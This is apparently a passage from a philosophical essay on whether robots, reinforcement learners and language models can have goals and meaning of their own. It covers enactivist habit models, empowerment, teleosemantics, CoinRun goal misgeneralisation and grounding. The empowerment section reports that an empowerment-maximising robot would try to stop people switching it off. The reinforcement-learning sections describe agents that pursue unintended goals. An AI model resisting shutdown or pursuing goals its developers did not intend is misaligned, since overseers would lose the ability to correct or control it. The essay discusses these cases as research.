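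Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots, so a robot that used to turn towards a light now turned away from it. In most cases this also drove neurons out of their range, so their connections began to change. The robots performed badly for a long time, but eventually they adapted and went towards the lights again. They could also adapt when he drastically changed the strength of the sensors or motors. None of these changes had occurred during their evolution.

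The robots recovered, even though a firing rate has nothing to do with light, because Di Paolo had selected for both stable neurons and approaching lights. In the networks that evolved, neurons tended to be stable when the robot was approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke call this link between stability and behavior "largely arbitrary", since a network could just as well settle into acceptable firing rates while its robot kept driving away from the light. They think better designs can reduce this problem but never remove it.

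The robot, then, maintains a set of firing rates. Di Paolo decided that these should have limits and that reaching lights should count as success, and his evolutionary program determined the rest. A neuron outside its range doesn't die or damage anything. The robot would go on existing even if all its neurons stayed outside their ranges permanently, whereas a bacterium dies when its energy reserve reaches zero. So the robot regulates itself impressively, but by a standard that Di Paolo gave it.

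### Habits that keep themselves going

Since nobody knew how to build a robot that produces its own body, Di Paolo suggested that a robot might produce its own habits instead. He proposed endowing robots "not with life, but with the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life". Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call the result sensorimotor autonomy. On this view, stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting can ground values, norms and goals much as metabolism does in a cell.

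A violinist's playing roughly illustrates the idea. She plays well because she has practised, and she keeps practising partly because she plays well. If she stops for some years, she will lose much of the skill. A cramped bow hand is bad for her playing even if it doesn't affect her survival. If a skill has its own norm in this way, enactivists can explain goals that have little to do with staying alive, and a machine might have such goals without a metabolism.

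This is the enactive route most open to machines, so it matters exactly what it demands. From Kiverstein and colleagues, and from the simulation by Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, one can put together five conditions:

1. The pattern runs through the whole loop, including the body and its surroundings, and isn't just something the machine stores.
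2. Whatever produces the pattern inside the machine fades unless the machine keeps performing it.
3. Performing the pattern renews whatever produces it.
4. Such patterns form a network, in which each one helps to sustain at least one other and depends on at least one other.
5. The machine regulates its dealings with its surroundings so as to protect this network.

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulated robot that meets the first three. Its controller has no neurons and no reward. It records what the robot has sensed and done as many "nodes". Each node stores a combination of sensor and motor readings, the direction in which those readings were changing, and a weight. When the robot is in a state like one it has been in before, the nearby nodes make its motors change as they did then. They also pull the robot back towards familiar states if it strays. *Corrigendum* (Egbert and Barandiaran,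 2015) corrects a mistake in the published formula for this pull, which should act only at right angles to the stored direction.

The weight *w* of a node changes over time according to a simple rule:

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*

Here *c* measures how close the robot's present state is to the node. It is 1 if they are identical, and practically 0 once they differ by a tenth of the full range of a sensor or motor. A node therefore loses one unit of weight per unit of time when *c* is practically 0, and gains nine when *c* is 1. A new node has a weight of 0 and an influence of 1. Its influence rises towards 2 as its weight increases and falls towards 0 as its weight decreases.

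| Time the robot spends exactly at the node | Change in weight per 10 time units | Influence after 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units in every 10 | +10 | 1.85 |
| 1 unit in every 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| None | −10 | 0.15 |

A node will hardly affect the robot unless the robot returns to it often enough. But the nodes also help determine where the robot goes. If a group of nodes steers the robot round a circuit that keeps bringing it back to them, both the nodes and the circuit will last.

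In the simplest experiment, the robot could only move back and forth along a line with a light on it. For 20 time units, a separate program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. Then the nodes took over, and the robot kept moving in the same way, at about the same speed and distance from the light. When Egbert and Barandiaran moved it elsewhere, it soon returned to the same movement.

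They then used a robot with two wheels and two light sensors in a flat arena. For 100 time units they trained it to drive straight to the light, wiggle towards it, or avoid it. Every 50 time units they moved it to a random place. After the training, the robot kept to whichever behaviour it had learned. The behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes would have without reinforcement, so by then it was maintaining itself.

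In the most important experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They gave it 5,000 nodes generated by random walks and let it run from many starting points. It fell into a few repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one, it drove round the light in a square with rounded corners. Robots with other random nodes developed habits of staying away from the light. Some habits didn't last, such as a tight loop that drifted a little closer to the light each time round until the robot reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement.

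The square with rounded corners came from the random nodes, the robot's body and the position of the light. Nobody chose it, since Egbert and Barandiaran wrote only the rule for weights, which includes nothing about squares or lights. The habit would disappear if someone blocked the robot's way for long enough. This is an advance on Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, in which the experimenter chose the task and nothing was at risk.

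Egbert and Barandiaran compare their model to a path across grass, which makes it harder to argue that the model contains norms. People walk where the grass is thin, their walking keeps it thin, and if they stop, the path grows over. Yet it seems strange to say that things can go badly for the path, which, like a candle flame, does nothing to keep itself from disappearing. The habits in the model do only slightly more. The pull towards familiar states corrects small deviations, but a node's influence falls with its weight, so when two habits compete for control, the one closer to disappearing has less power to bring the robot back. A habit that was adaptive in Di Paolo's sense would do more to preserve itself as the danger grew.

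Egbert and Barandiaran say they haven't yet explored how habits might adapt in order to persist. They also leave open whether one habit is enough for genuine autonomy or whether it takes an "ecology" of habits that regulate one another. The five conditions suggest it takes an ecology.

It is also unclear whose norm it would be. A smoker's habit keeps itself going while harming the smoker, so a missed cigarette is bad for the habit but good for the smoker. If a robot has only one habit and no other needs, the habit has nothing else to harm, but the robot also has little besides the habit for the norm to belong to. A network of habits would help, because a new habit could then be good or bad for the rest of what the robot does. For example, a cramped bow hand is a problem for a violinist because it interferes with everything else she does with that hand.

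The model does little to show what the robot's habit is about. The habit may be only about keeping certain sensor readings in a certain rhythm, even though an observer would probably say that the robot is circling the light. It would continue just as well if someone removed the light and fed the sensors the same readings.

### Keeping options open

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose something that any robot could try to maintain, whatever its body or task. Empowerment measures how much a robot's choice of action can affect what it senses afterwards. Claude Shannon's theory of communication has a measure for how much information a telephone line can carry, called its channel capacity. Guckelsberger and Salge treat the robot's surroundings as the line, with the robot's actions going in at one end and its later sensations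 coming out at the other:

empowerment = max *I*(*S*; *A*)

*A* is the action, *S* is what the robot senses next, and *I* is the information either gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the robot could distribute its choices among the available actions.

Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can try to step north, south, east or west, and its only sensor reports which tile it is on. If a wall blocks a step, the robot stays where it is. If nothing is random, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings it could produce.

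| Situation | Possible next readings | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment will leave a dead end and head for open floor, even though nobody programmed it to avoid dead ends. Its empowerment depends on the options it has, whether or not it uses them. If its sensor breaks and always gives the same reading, its empowerment is 0 everywhere, because it can no longer detect any effect of its actions.

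Guckelsberger and Salge suggest that zero empowerment marks the edge of a robot's viability, since a robot that can't affect or observe anything can't do anything to recover. They point out that even a robot with a full battery has no empowerment if someone switches it off, so a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people switching it off. They also argue that maintaining empowerment preserves the ability to keep maintaining it, and that this circular process amounts to the self-sustaining organisation enactivists ask for.

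Empowerment gives a robot a graded way to tell better situations from worse ones, which is much of what adaptivity requires. The claim about viability is harder to accept, because a system can have no empowerment and still be viable. A patient under general anaesthetic can't choose actions or perceive their effects, but her body keeps itself going and she wakes up when the drug wears off. A robot in a cupboard has no empowerment either, and it may still be in working order years later. Guckelsberger and Salge admit that maximising empowerment won't by itself make a robot's existence precarious, and that most robots don't need to keep repairing themselves. The robot on the tiled floor could keep its empowerment at 2 bits forever, and none of its parts would depend on its doing so. Someone also chose empowerment as the quantity it maximises, and could have chosen another, such as the number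 of times it has visited the north wall.

### Avoiding surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from the fact that living things stay within a small range of the states their matter could be in. A healthy person's temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees, so a reading of 41 is improbable, or "surprising", for a human body. The surprise of a reading with probability *p* is −log *p*, the same formula as for a language model's error. Organisms usually can't calculate surprise directly, but free energy is easier to work with and is never less than the surprise. A system can reduce free energy by improving its estimate of what is causing its sensations, or by acting so that its sensations are less surprising. Friston's followers call the selection of such actions active inference.

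Kiverstein and colleagues hope that this mathematics can describe sensorimotor autonomy, but they admit that it also describes things that plainly lack it. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can synchronise. The movement of each then carries information about the other, so the mathematics can describe each as inferring what the other is doing. They call this "mere" active inference. In *adaptive* active inference, a system selects actions according to how much free energy it expects in future, and so can change its relation to its surroundings. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food this way.

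Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two objections from other enactivists. The first is that organisms go through transformations such as metamorphosis, and what they learn depends on the path they took, while a system that keeps returning to the same steady state seems to retain no trace of its history. The second, from Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, is that the mathematics strictly applies only where a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, though Barandiaran and colleagues had made an asymmetry between them a condition of agency. Kiverstein and colleagues reply to the first objection that some systems move from one temporary pattern to another without ever settling, and that active inference might describe these too. They add that, as far as they knew in 2022, nobody had yet built the models that would show this.

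Even if somebody builds such systems, the free-energy principle won't settle whether a goal belongs to the system or to its programmer. According to the principle, a system tends to stay in the states that are probable for it, but in a simulation the programmer usually decides which states those are. A simulated bacterium that "expects" to be near food, and moves to make that expectation true, is in much the same position as Di Paolo's robot with its acceptable firing rates. Kiverstein and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they say that the free-energy principle can't explain where meaning comes from without enactivism.

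### How meaning could make a difference

Tom Froese and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi raised a more general worry in 2019. Suppose that a robot has states that matter to it. If its present state and inputs determine what it does next, an engineer who knows them can predict its behaviour without mentioning that anything matters to it, so the meaning seems to make no difference to what happens. Egbert and Barandiaran's controller is deterministic, so the worry applies directly to their robot. Froese and Taguchi, like some other critics, think that organisms, perhaps unlike such machines, aren't well described as systems whose present state determines the next.

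This is a real puzzle, but it applies to organisms as well as machines. A chemist who knew enough about a bacterium could presumably predict when it would tumble without mentioning food. Just making the robot less predictable wouldn't help, since a random number generator doesn't respond to meaning either. A more promising answer is that the robot's organisation explains things that a list of its successive states leaves out. The robot goes back to circling the light after someone moves it because earlier circling strengthened the nodes that make it circle. If the circling hadn't sustained itself in this way, the robot would be doing something else. The organisation therefore affects what happens, even in a deterministic machine, though Froese and Taguchi might reply that this is an effect of the organisation and not of meaning.

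### Whether the machine has to be alive

Some enactivists think that only a living thing can have goals of its own, and others think that the right organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. Varela gave the second group their main argument in the late 1970s. He noticed that people were applying "autopoiesis" to things like social institutions, which don't make their own molecules. He introduced the broader idea of autonomy, which requires only that a system's processes sustain one another as a unit. Varela thought that nervous systems and immune systems meet this requirement, and if they do, a network of habits could in principle meet it too.

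The case for requiring life rests on precariousness. In the habit model, a node fades because a line of code subtracts one from its weight. The programmer could delete that line, or save all the weights and restore them later, but nobody can remove a cell's tendency to fall apart. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge this difference and say that their model has no thermodynamics. Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. They treat such models as a kind of thought experiment. They also allow that materials and energy may turn out to matter as much as organisation, and Bich and Arnellos would go further.

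But Jonas's contrast between machines and organisms is less sharp than it looks. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years with its metabolism almost stopped, and it grows again after thawing. So an organism can stop and start again, much like a robot. Someone who thinks that life is required can reply that the cold also stops the cell from decaying, and that at temperatures where it can live, it has to keep working. But then the requirement is only that a system would decay if it stopped working, and a physical robot could meet that requirement without being alive. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to exist by continually doing something.

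Some roboticists have begun working on the material side. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues describe robots made of magnetic bars that can lengthen, shorten and join together. The robots can grow by taking in bars from their surroundings or from other robots. One tetrahedral robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick, and went downhill faster. This is metabolism in the sense that the robot builds itself from material it finds. But the robot doesn't make the bars, and it could stop taking them in without falling apart. To meet Froese and Ziemke's requirement in its own body, it would need parts that wear out quickly enough to matter, and would have to use those parts to find or make their replacements.

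## A reinforcement learner and the goal its training gave it

Engineers can get a machine without a self-maintaining body to behave as if it had a goal by rewarding it for some result until it reliably brings that result about. Perhaps its training history then determines what its goal is about, whether or not the machine has anything to maintain. A well-developed philosophical theory of this kind is the main rival to the enactivist account, and a simple video game is a good test of it.

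### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from touching the coin, which also ends the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. Training used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation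 but appears to use them for a different goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin on 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent on 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

This was an early demonstration with small networks, and the failure in CoinRun was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often if 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere, even though their position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level. Changing the training objective can also help. Standard training maximises average reward, and a rare level on which the agent misses the coin barely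 affects that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the agent's worst regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Methods based on regret were more robust in simple grid worlds. The original experiment is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI system can acquire goals that its developers didn't intend.

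### The coin, the wall or the reward

Even if the agent wasn't after the coin, reaching the end of the level isn't quite the right description of its goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time.

The network had a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to determine which actions to make more likely. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin in the picture made no detectable difference. In the tests with the permeable wall, the estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent didn't stay there. So two parts of one network, trained together on the same rewards, favoured different things, and neither favoured the coin.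 It may be a mistake to look for a single goal in such an agent.

The reward is the least likely candidate. The training algorithm used the points to adjust the network, and the agent received only images. The reward explains how the agent came to run right, but once training was over, the agent would have played the same way even if the researchers had stopped awarding points.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test of what an agent intends. If an agent runs to the end of the level to get the coin, it should stop running there when someone puts the coin right in front of it. The standard agent keeps going, but an agent trained with coins in varied places stops, which by this test means it intended to get the coin.

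Other researchers have looked inside a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and afterwards the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network nonetheless contains circuits that track the cheese, and that the researchers could redirect it by changing its internal activity. Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended partly on the maze's layout.

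Goals like these can be surprisingly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never been rewarded for having consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. Agents that later trained with a second object also kept some preference for features of the first.

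But consistent choices don't establish what a preference is for. Brown and Young's agents generally gave more weight to an object's shape than to its colour. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward did not specify which feature mattered in either case.

### What a state was selected for

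All these experiments assume that a state inside a machine can be about a coin or a piece of cheese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that one simple explanation, that a state is about whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her thought is about whatever causes it, it was about cats and small foxes all along, so she hasn't made a mistake.

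Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how mistakes are possible. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved past hearts for doing so. A diseased heart still has that function even if it can't perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating cats even when a fox sets it off. Most supporters think that learning can also supply functions, so a network's training might do so without any metabolism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this idea to language models.

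Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed two of the best-known versions in the 1980s. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Learning has connected a state of its visual system to pecking because that state indicates red pellets, so the state now represents red pellets.

Millikan pays more attention to how a creature uses a signal. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive. The splash is about danger because diving helped past beavers survive when there was danger, which is why selection preserved the response. False alarms can be common, as long as the signal was right often enough to be useful. David Papineau applied the same approach to desires, arguing that a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour it.

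Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a system goals in this way. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it faces next, unlike those of a program that learns from feedback to label photographs, whose answer to one photograph has no effect on which comes next. In CoinRun, the learner has to make many moves that bring no reward themselves, such as getting past an obstacle, to reach the coin. Training preserves these moves because of what they lead to. Butlin thinks a system trained this way has goals and keeps them after training stops.

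The CoinRun agent's goal is harder to identify. Training favoured running right because it led to the coin, and only the coin earned a reward. So on Papineau's theory, and probably on Millikan's, the agent still had the goal of getting the coin when it ran past one, but it was wrong about where coins are.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski proposed a very similar case in 1992 as an objection to Millikan. Imaginary creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to see something of that colour. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state is about the absence of snorf, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Pietroski pointed out that the kimu would eagerly approach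 the snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, which is much the same change that Langosco and colleagues made when they moved the coin.

Millikan accepts this conclusion about the kimu. But it doesn't help anyone predict what the CoinRun agent will do next, because "it wants to go right" predicts the agent's behaviour and "it wants the coin" doesn't. Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics does better here. She holds that a perceptual state is about the feature the system was selected to respond to, and nothing can be selected for a response it never had. The kimu's state is then about red, and the CoinRun agent's states are about walls and obstacles. But Neander's theory covers only perception, and we still have to mention the coin to explain why the agent tends to run right at all.

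### Magnets and ambiguous training

Dretske himself raised this difficulty in 1986. Tiny magnets inside some marine bacteria guide them down to the oxygen-free mud where they live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The tiny magnets have then misrepresented the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

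An enactivist can at least say that the bacterium has failed, because it is dead. The CoinRun agent has no standard of failure apart from the reward, so whether it has failed depends even more on how one describes its training.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to be about, so the state must be about the thing itself. Philosophers disagree about whether this works. A more practical option for engineers is to vary the coin's position during training, so that going right no longer reliably leads to the coin. With enough variation, "go right" no longer describes what the agent learned.

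The goal could still be about other things. Touching the coin always ended the level, so training never distinguished getting the coin from finishing the level alive. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. More varied training can narrow down what a goal is about, but only by separating possibilities that would otherwise occur together.

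### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson described a stranger problem in 1987. He imagined particles in a swamp coming together by coincidence to form an exact physical duplicate of himself, which he called Swampman. Swampman talks about philosophy as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs or desires about anything.

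Millikan and Neander accept this. They compare thoughts with water, which turned out to be H₂O regardless of what people had imagined, and say that thoughts may likewise turn out to require a certain kind of history. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea also accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first. But Shea's theory counts what has helped a system survive as well as what evolution selected, so Swampman could presumably acquire content as he fed himself.

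A random number generator could in principle produce an exact duplicate of the CoinRun agent, but this is too unlikely to matter. Copying the agent's file is a different case, because the copy owes its structure to the original's training. Butlin describes a much more realistic case, in which an engineer records what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and trains a second network on those records to give the same responses. The second network would behave just like the first, but on Butlin's view only the first would be an agent, because the consequences of the second network's actions played no part in its training. Butlin accepts both this result and the one about Swampman. This result is still uncomfortable, because two machines could run past the same coin in the same way and only one of them would have been trying to do anything.

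### Who sets the standard

Enactivists can grant that training gives the agent's states content and still object that somebody else chose the reward. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) make this point from within reinforcement learning in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*; Sutton co-wrote the field's best-known textbook. They ask whether a system can evaluate how well it is doing, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A thermostat can track how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner can go further and learn whether a whole course of action was worthwhile, including its much later effects. But both systems get their standard from outside, as a target or a reward function.

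One reply is that the bacterium didn't choose its standards either. Natural selection made it need sugar, by a process that resembles training. Butlin points out that selection changes which traits are common in a population according to how many offspring organisms leave, while training changes a network's weights according to the feedback it gets.

The two processes can go wrong in similar ways. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selects for reproductive success, but people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They found a similar mismatch in an agent trained on a game in which opening chests earned a reward and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't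 need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a standard with an outside origin can't be a system's own. Enactivists shouldn't think that, because bacteria that people have modified to make insulin still have their own need for food. On the enactive view, whether a standard is a system's own depends on why it applies now. A bacterium that came together by chance this morning would still starve without food, so on this view it would have a norm immediately, whereas on the teleosemantic view Swampman has no beliefs or desires.

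The CoinRun agent has the history but lacks the present need. If it misses the coin after training, nothing happens to it. Missing the coin during training changes the network, but nothing in the network works to prevent those changes.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Suppose that the reward depended on the agent's own condition instead. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that this is how reward works in animals. An animal has to keep quantities such as its blood sugar and temperature close to certain values, called set points. Its drive, *D*, is its distance from them, and the reward for any event is the amount by which the event reduces the drive:

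reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

If the only quantity is energy, *h*, and its set point is 10, the simplest drive is *D* = |10 − *h*|. Here are three meals of three units each:

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The last meal earns a negative reward because it leaves the animal further above the set point than it had been below. In this simple version, a very hungry animal gets no more reward from a meal than a slightly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer drives that rise more steeply as the animal gets further from the set point. If the drive is the square of the distance, for example, the three meals earn 27, 9 and −3.

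They prove that an animal that maximises its rewards also keeps its total deviation from the set points as small as possible, but only if later rewards count for less. Suppose an animal starts at 4. It could go straight to 10 and stay there for two more steps, earning 6, 0 and 0. Or it could drop to 1, stay there for a step and then go to 10, earning −3, 0 and 9. Both add up to 6, so if later rewards counted just as much, the animal would have no reason to avoid nearly starving. If each step of delay takes a tenth off the value of a reward, the direct route is worth 6 and the detour only about 4.3.

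An animal that learns from such rewards can also learn to counter a disturbance before it happens. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal then came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner acquired the same response. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity covers only dangers already under way, so in this respect the learner does more than his definition requires. A set point also makes some safe states better than others, which Barrett thought enactive norms couldn't do.

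In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) say that this approach lets a machine learn without a reward system defined outside its body. But in a simulation, a programmer still has to choose the quantity and its set point. Calling the quantity energy doesn't change what the learner does, just as calling an input hunger made no difference to Parisi's robot. Even at zero, the learner only receives a penalty and keeps running unless the programmer adds a rule to stop it.

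*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that the quantities in homeostatic learning aren't arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. Whether that is true of a given machine depends on how it works, not on what the programmer calls the quantities. One way to test this is to change the set point. If a programmer changes it from 10 to 2, the simulated learner will keep its energy near 2 and function just as well. An animal whose brain aimed for a fifth of its normal blood sugar would die, even though it would be earning its rewards.

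An animal's reward system can therefore be wrong about what the animal needs. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals overeat very tasty food because its taste leads them to overestimate how much good it will do them. The simulated learner can misjudge how far a meal will move it towards its set point, but the set point can't be wrong, because the learner has no separate need that the set point could fail to match. Homeostatic reward doesn't give an agent a need, though it is a good way for an agent to look after a need it already has.

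## A language model trained only on text

The CoinRun agent's moves changed what it saw next, and its training depended on whether it touched a coin. A language model in the first stage of its training has nothing like this. It predicts the next token of a passage that somebody has already written, and its predictions don't change the rest of the passage. By the end of this stage, it has processed the word "coin" millions of times without any contact with a coin. If its states can be about coins anyway, then content, as distinct from ownership, doesn't require direct contact with the things it concerns.

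### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text alone isn't enough to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

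The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which is how B used to answer messages with similar wording. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to defend herself, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

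The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language. Bender and Koller take this to be what a speaker wants to communicate. Meaning is then a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* an intention it can convey, and understanding is working out *i* from *e*.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text has access only to form, such as marks, sounds or bytes.
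3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They also predicted that a system's lack of meaning will eventually show, because people always have new things to talk about.

The second step is harder to apply than it looks. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on a public website and then asking it to run a program. They think this would be absurdly unfair, because the code doesn't include what programs do when they run. But some of the code consists of tests that state what a program should output for a given input. They accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary text also contains many records of what happened when people did things, so "only form" may leave out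 less than they supposed.

Bender and Koller's prediction has failed. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a story about a man with some sticks who was being chased by a bear. One of its continuations was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced "eight", and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. A few months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it got two-digit additions right almost every time. Current assistants also give sensible advice about catapults and bears, though their developers have trained them on more than raw text.

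Bender and Koller had reasoned that, without meaning, the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, but evidently a network can find patterns general enough to cover messages that nobody has sent before. Bender and Koller also said that a system would seem to contradict their conclusion if it learned from separate collections of text in two languages and translated as well as systems that learned from translations. Language models now translate very well, but they don't quite meet this condition, because the web text they learn from includes many translations.

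The conceptual claim doesn't depend on the prediction. If the octopus had sent A good advice, she would have taken it to be about sticks and bears whether or not the octopus connected it with either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the point more precisely with an imagined community whose language has the same grammar as English and produces text with the same statistics, but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on their text would plausibly have the same weights as one trained on ours.

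If a community used "rain" to mean sunshine but still wrote the same sentences we do, it would also have to change the meanings of "umbrella", "wet" and "cloud". The patterns in a large body of text therefore rule out most ways of reinterpreting it, but not all. Something other than the patterns has to determine which things the words are about.

### Five kinds of grounding

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who wrote *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that history can settle it. The two models would have the same weights, but different things in the world would have caused the text they learned from. They begin by distinguishing five things that researchers call grounding:

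| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Dog" and a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Different speakers' interpretations | Two people checking that they mean the same thing by "dog" |
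| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem was sensorimotor grounding. But a stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so we still need to explain why it is about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the same problem in relational, communicative and epistemic grounding, which all connect representations to other representations. Only referential grounding connects them to things in the world, so they conclude that a language model would need this kind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind needed but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

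The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, from February 2026, takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection to it. The state must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Text can meet the causal condition indirectly. Rain makes people write about rain, and their writing shapes the network. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium. Unlike a language model, which has only text, these people have handled metal and felt heat, so they have something to build on. In a later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that the model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference. It would matter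 a great deal if the model had to work out for itself what "metal" refers to, like the learner with the Chinese dictionary, but the causal condition requires only that information about metal reaches the model.

Selection is the harder condition to meet. When a network learns to predict text, success means matching the text, even if the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly appeal to feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness. Suppose this training favours "Canberra" as the capital of Australia because Canberra is the capital. The states that help produce this answer then have the function of carrying information about Australia. If the model later answers "Sydney", it has made an error about Australia and not just a poor prediction about text.

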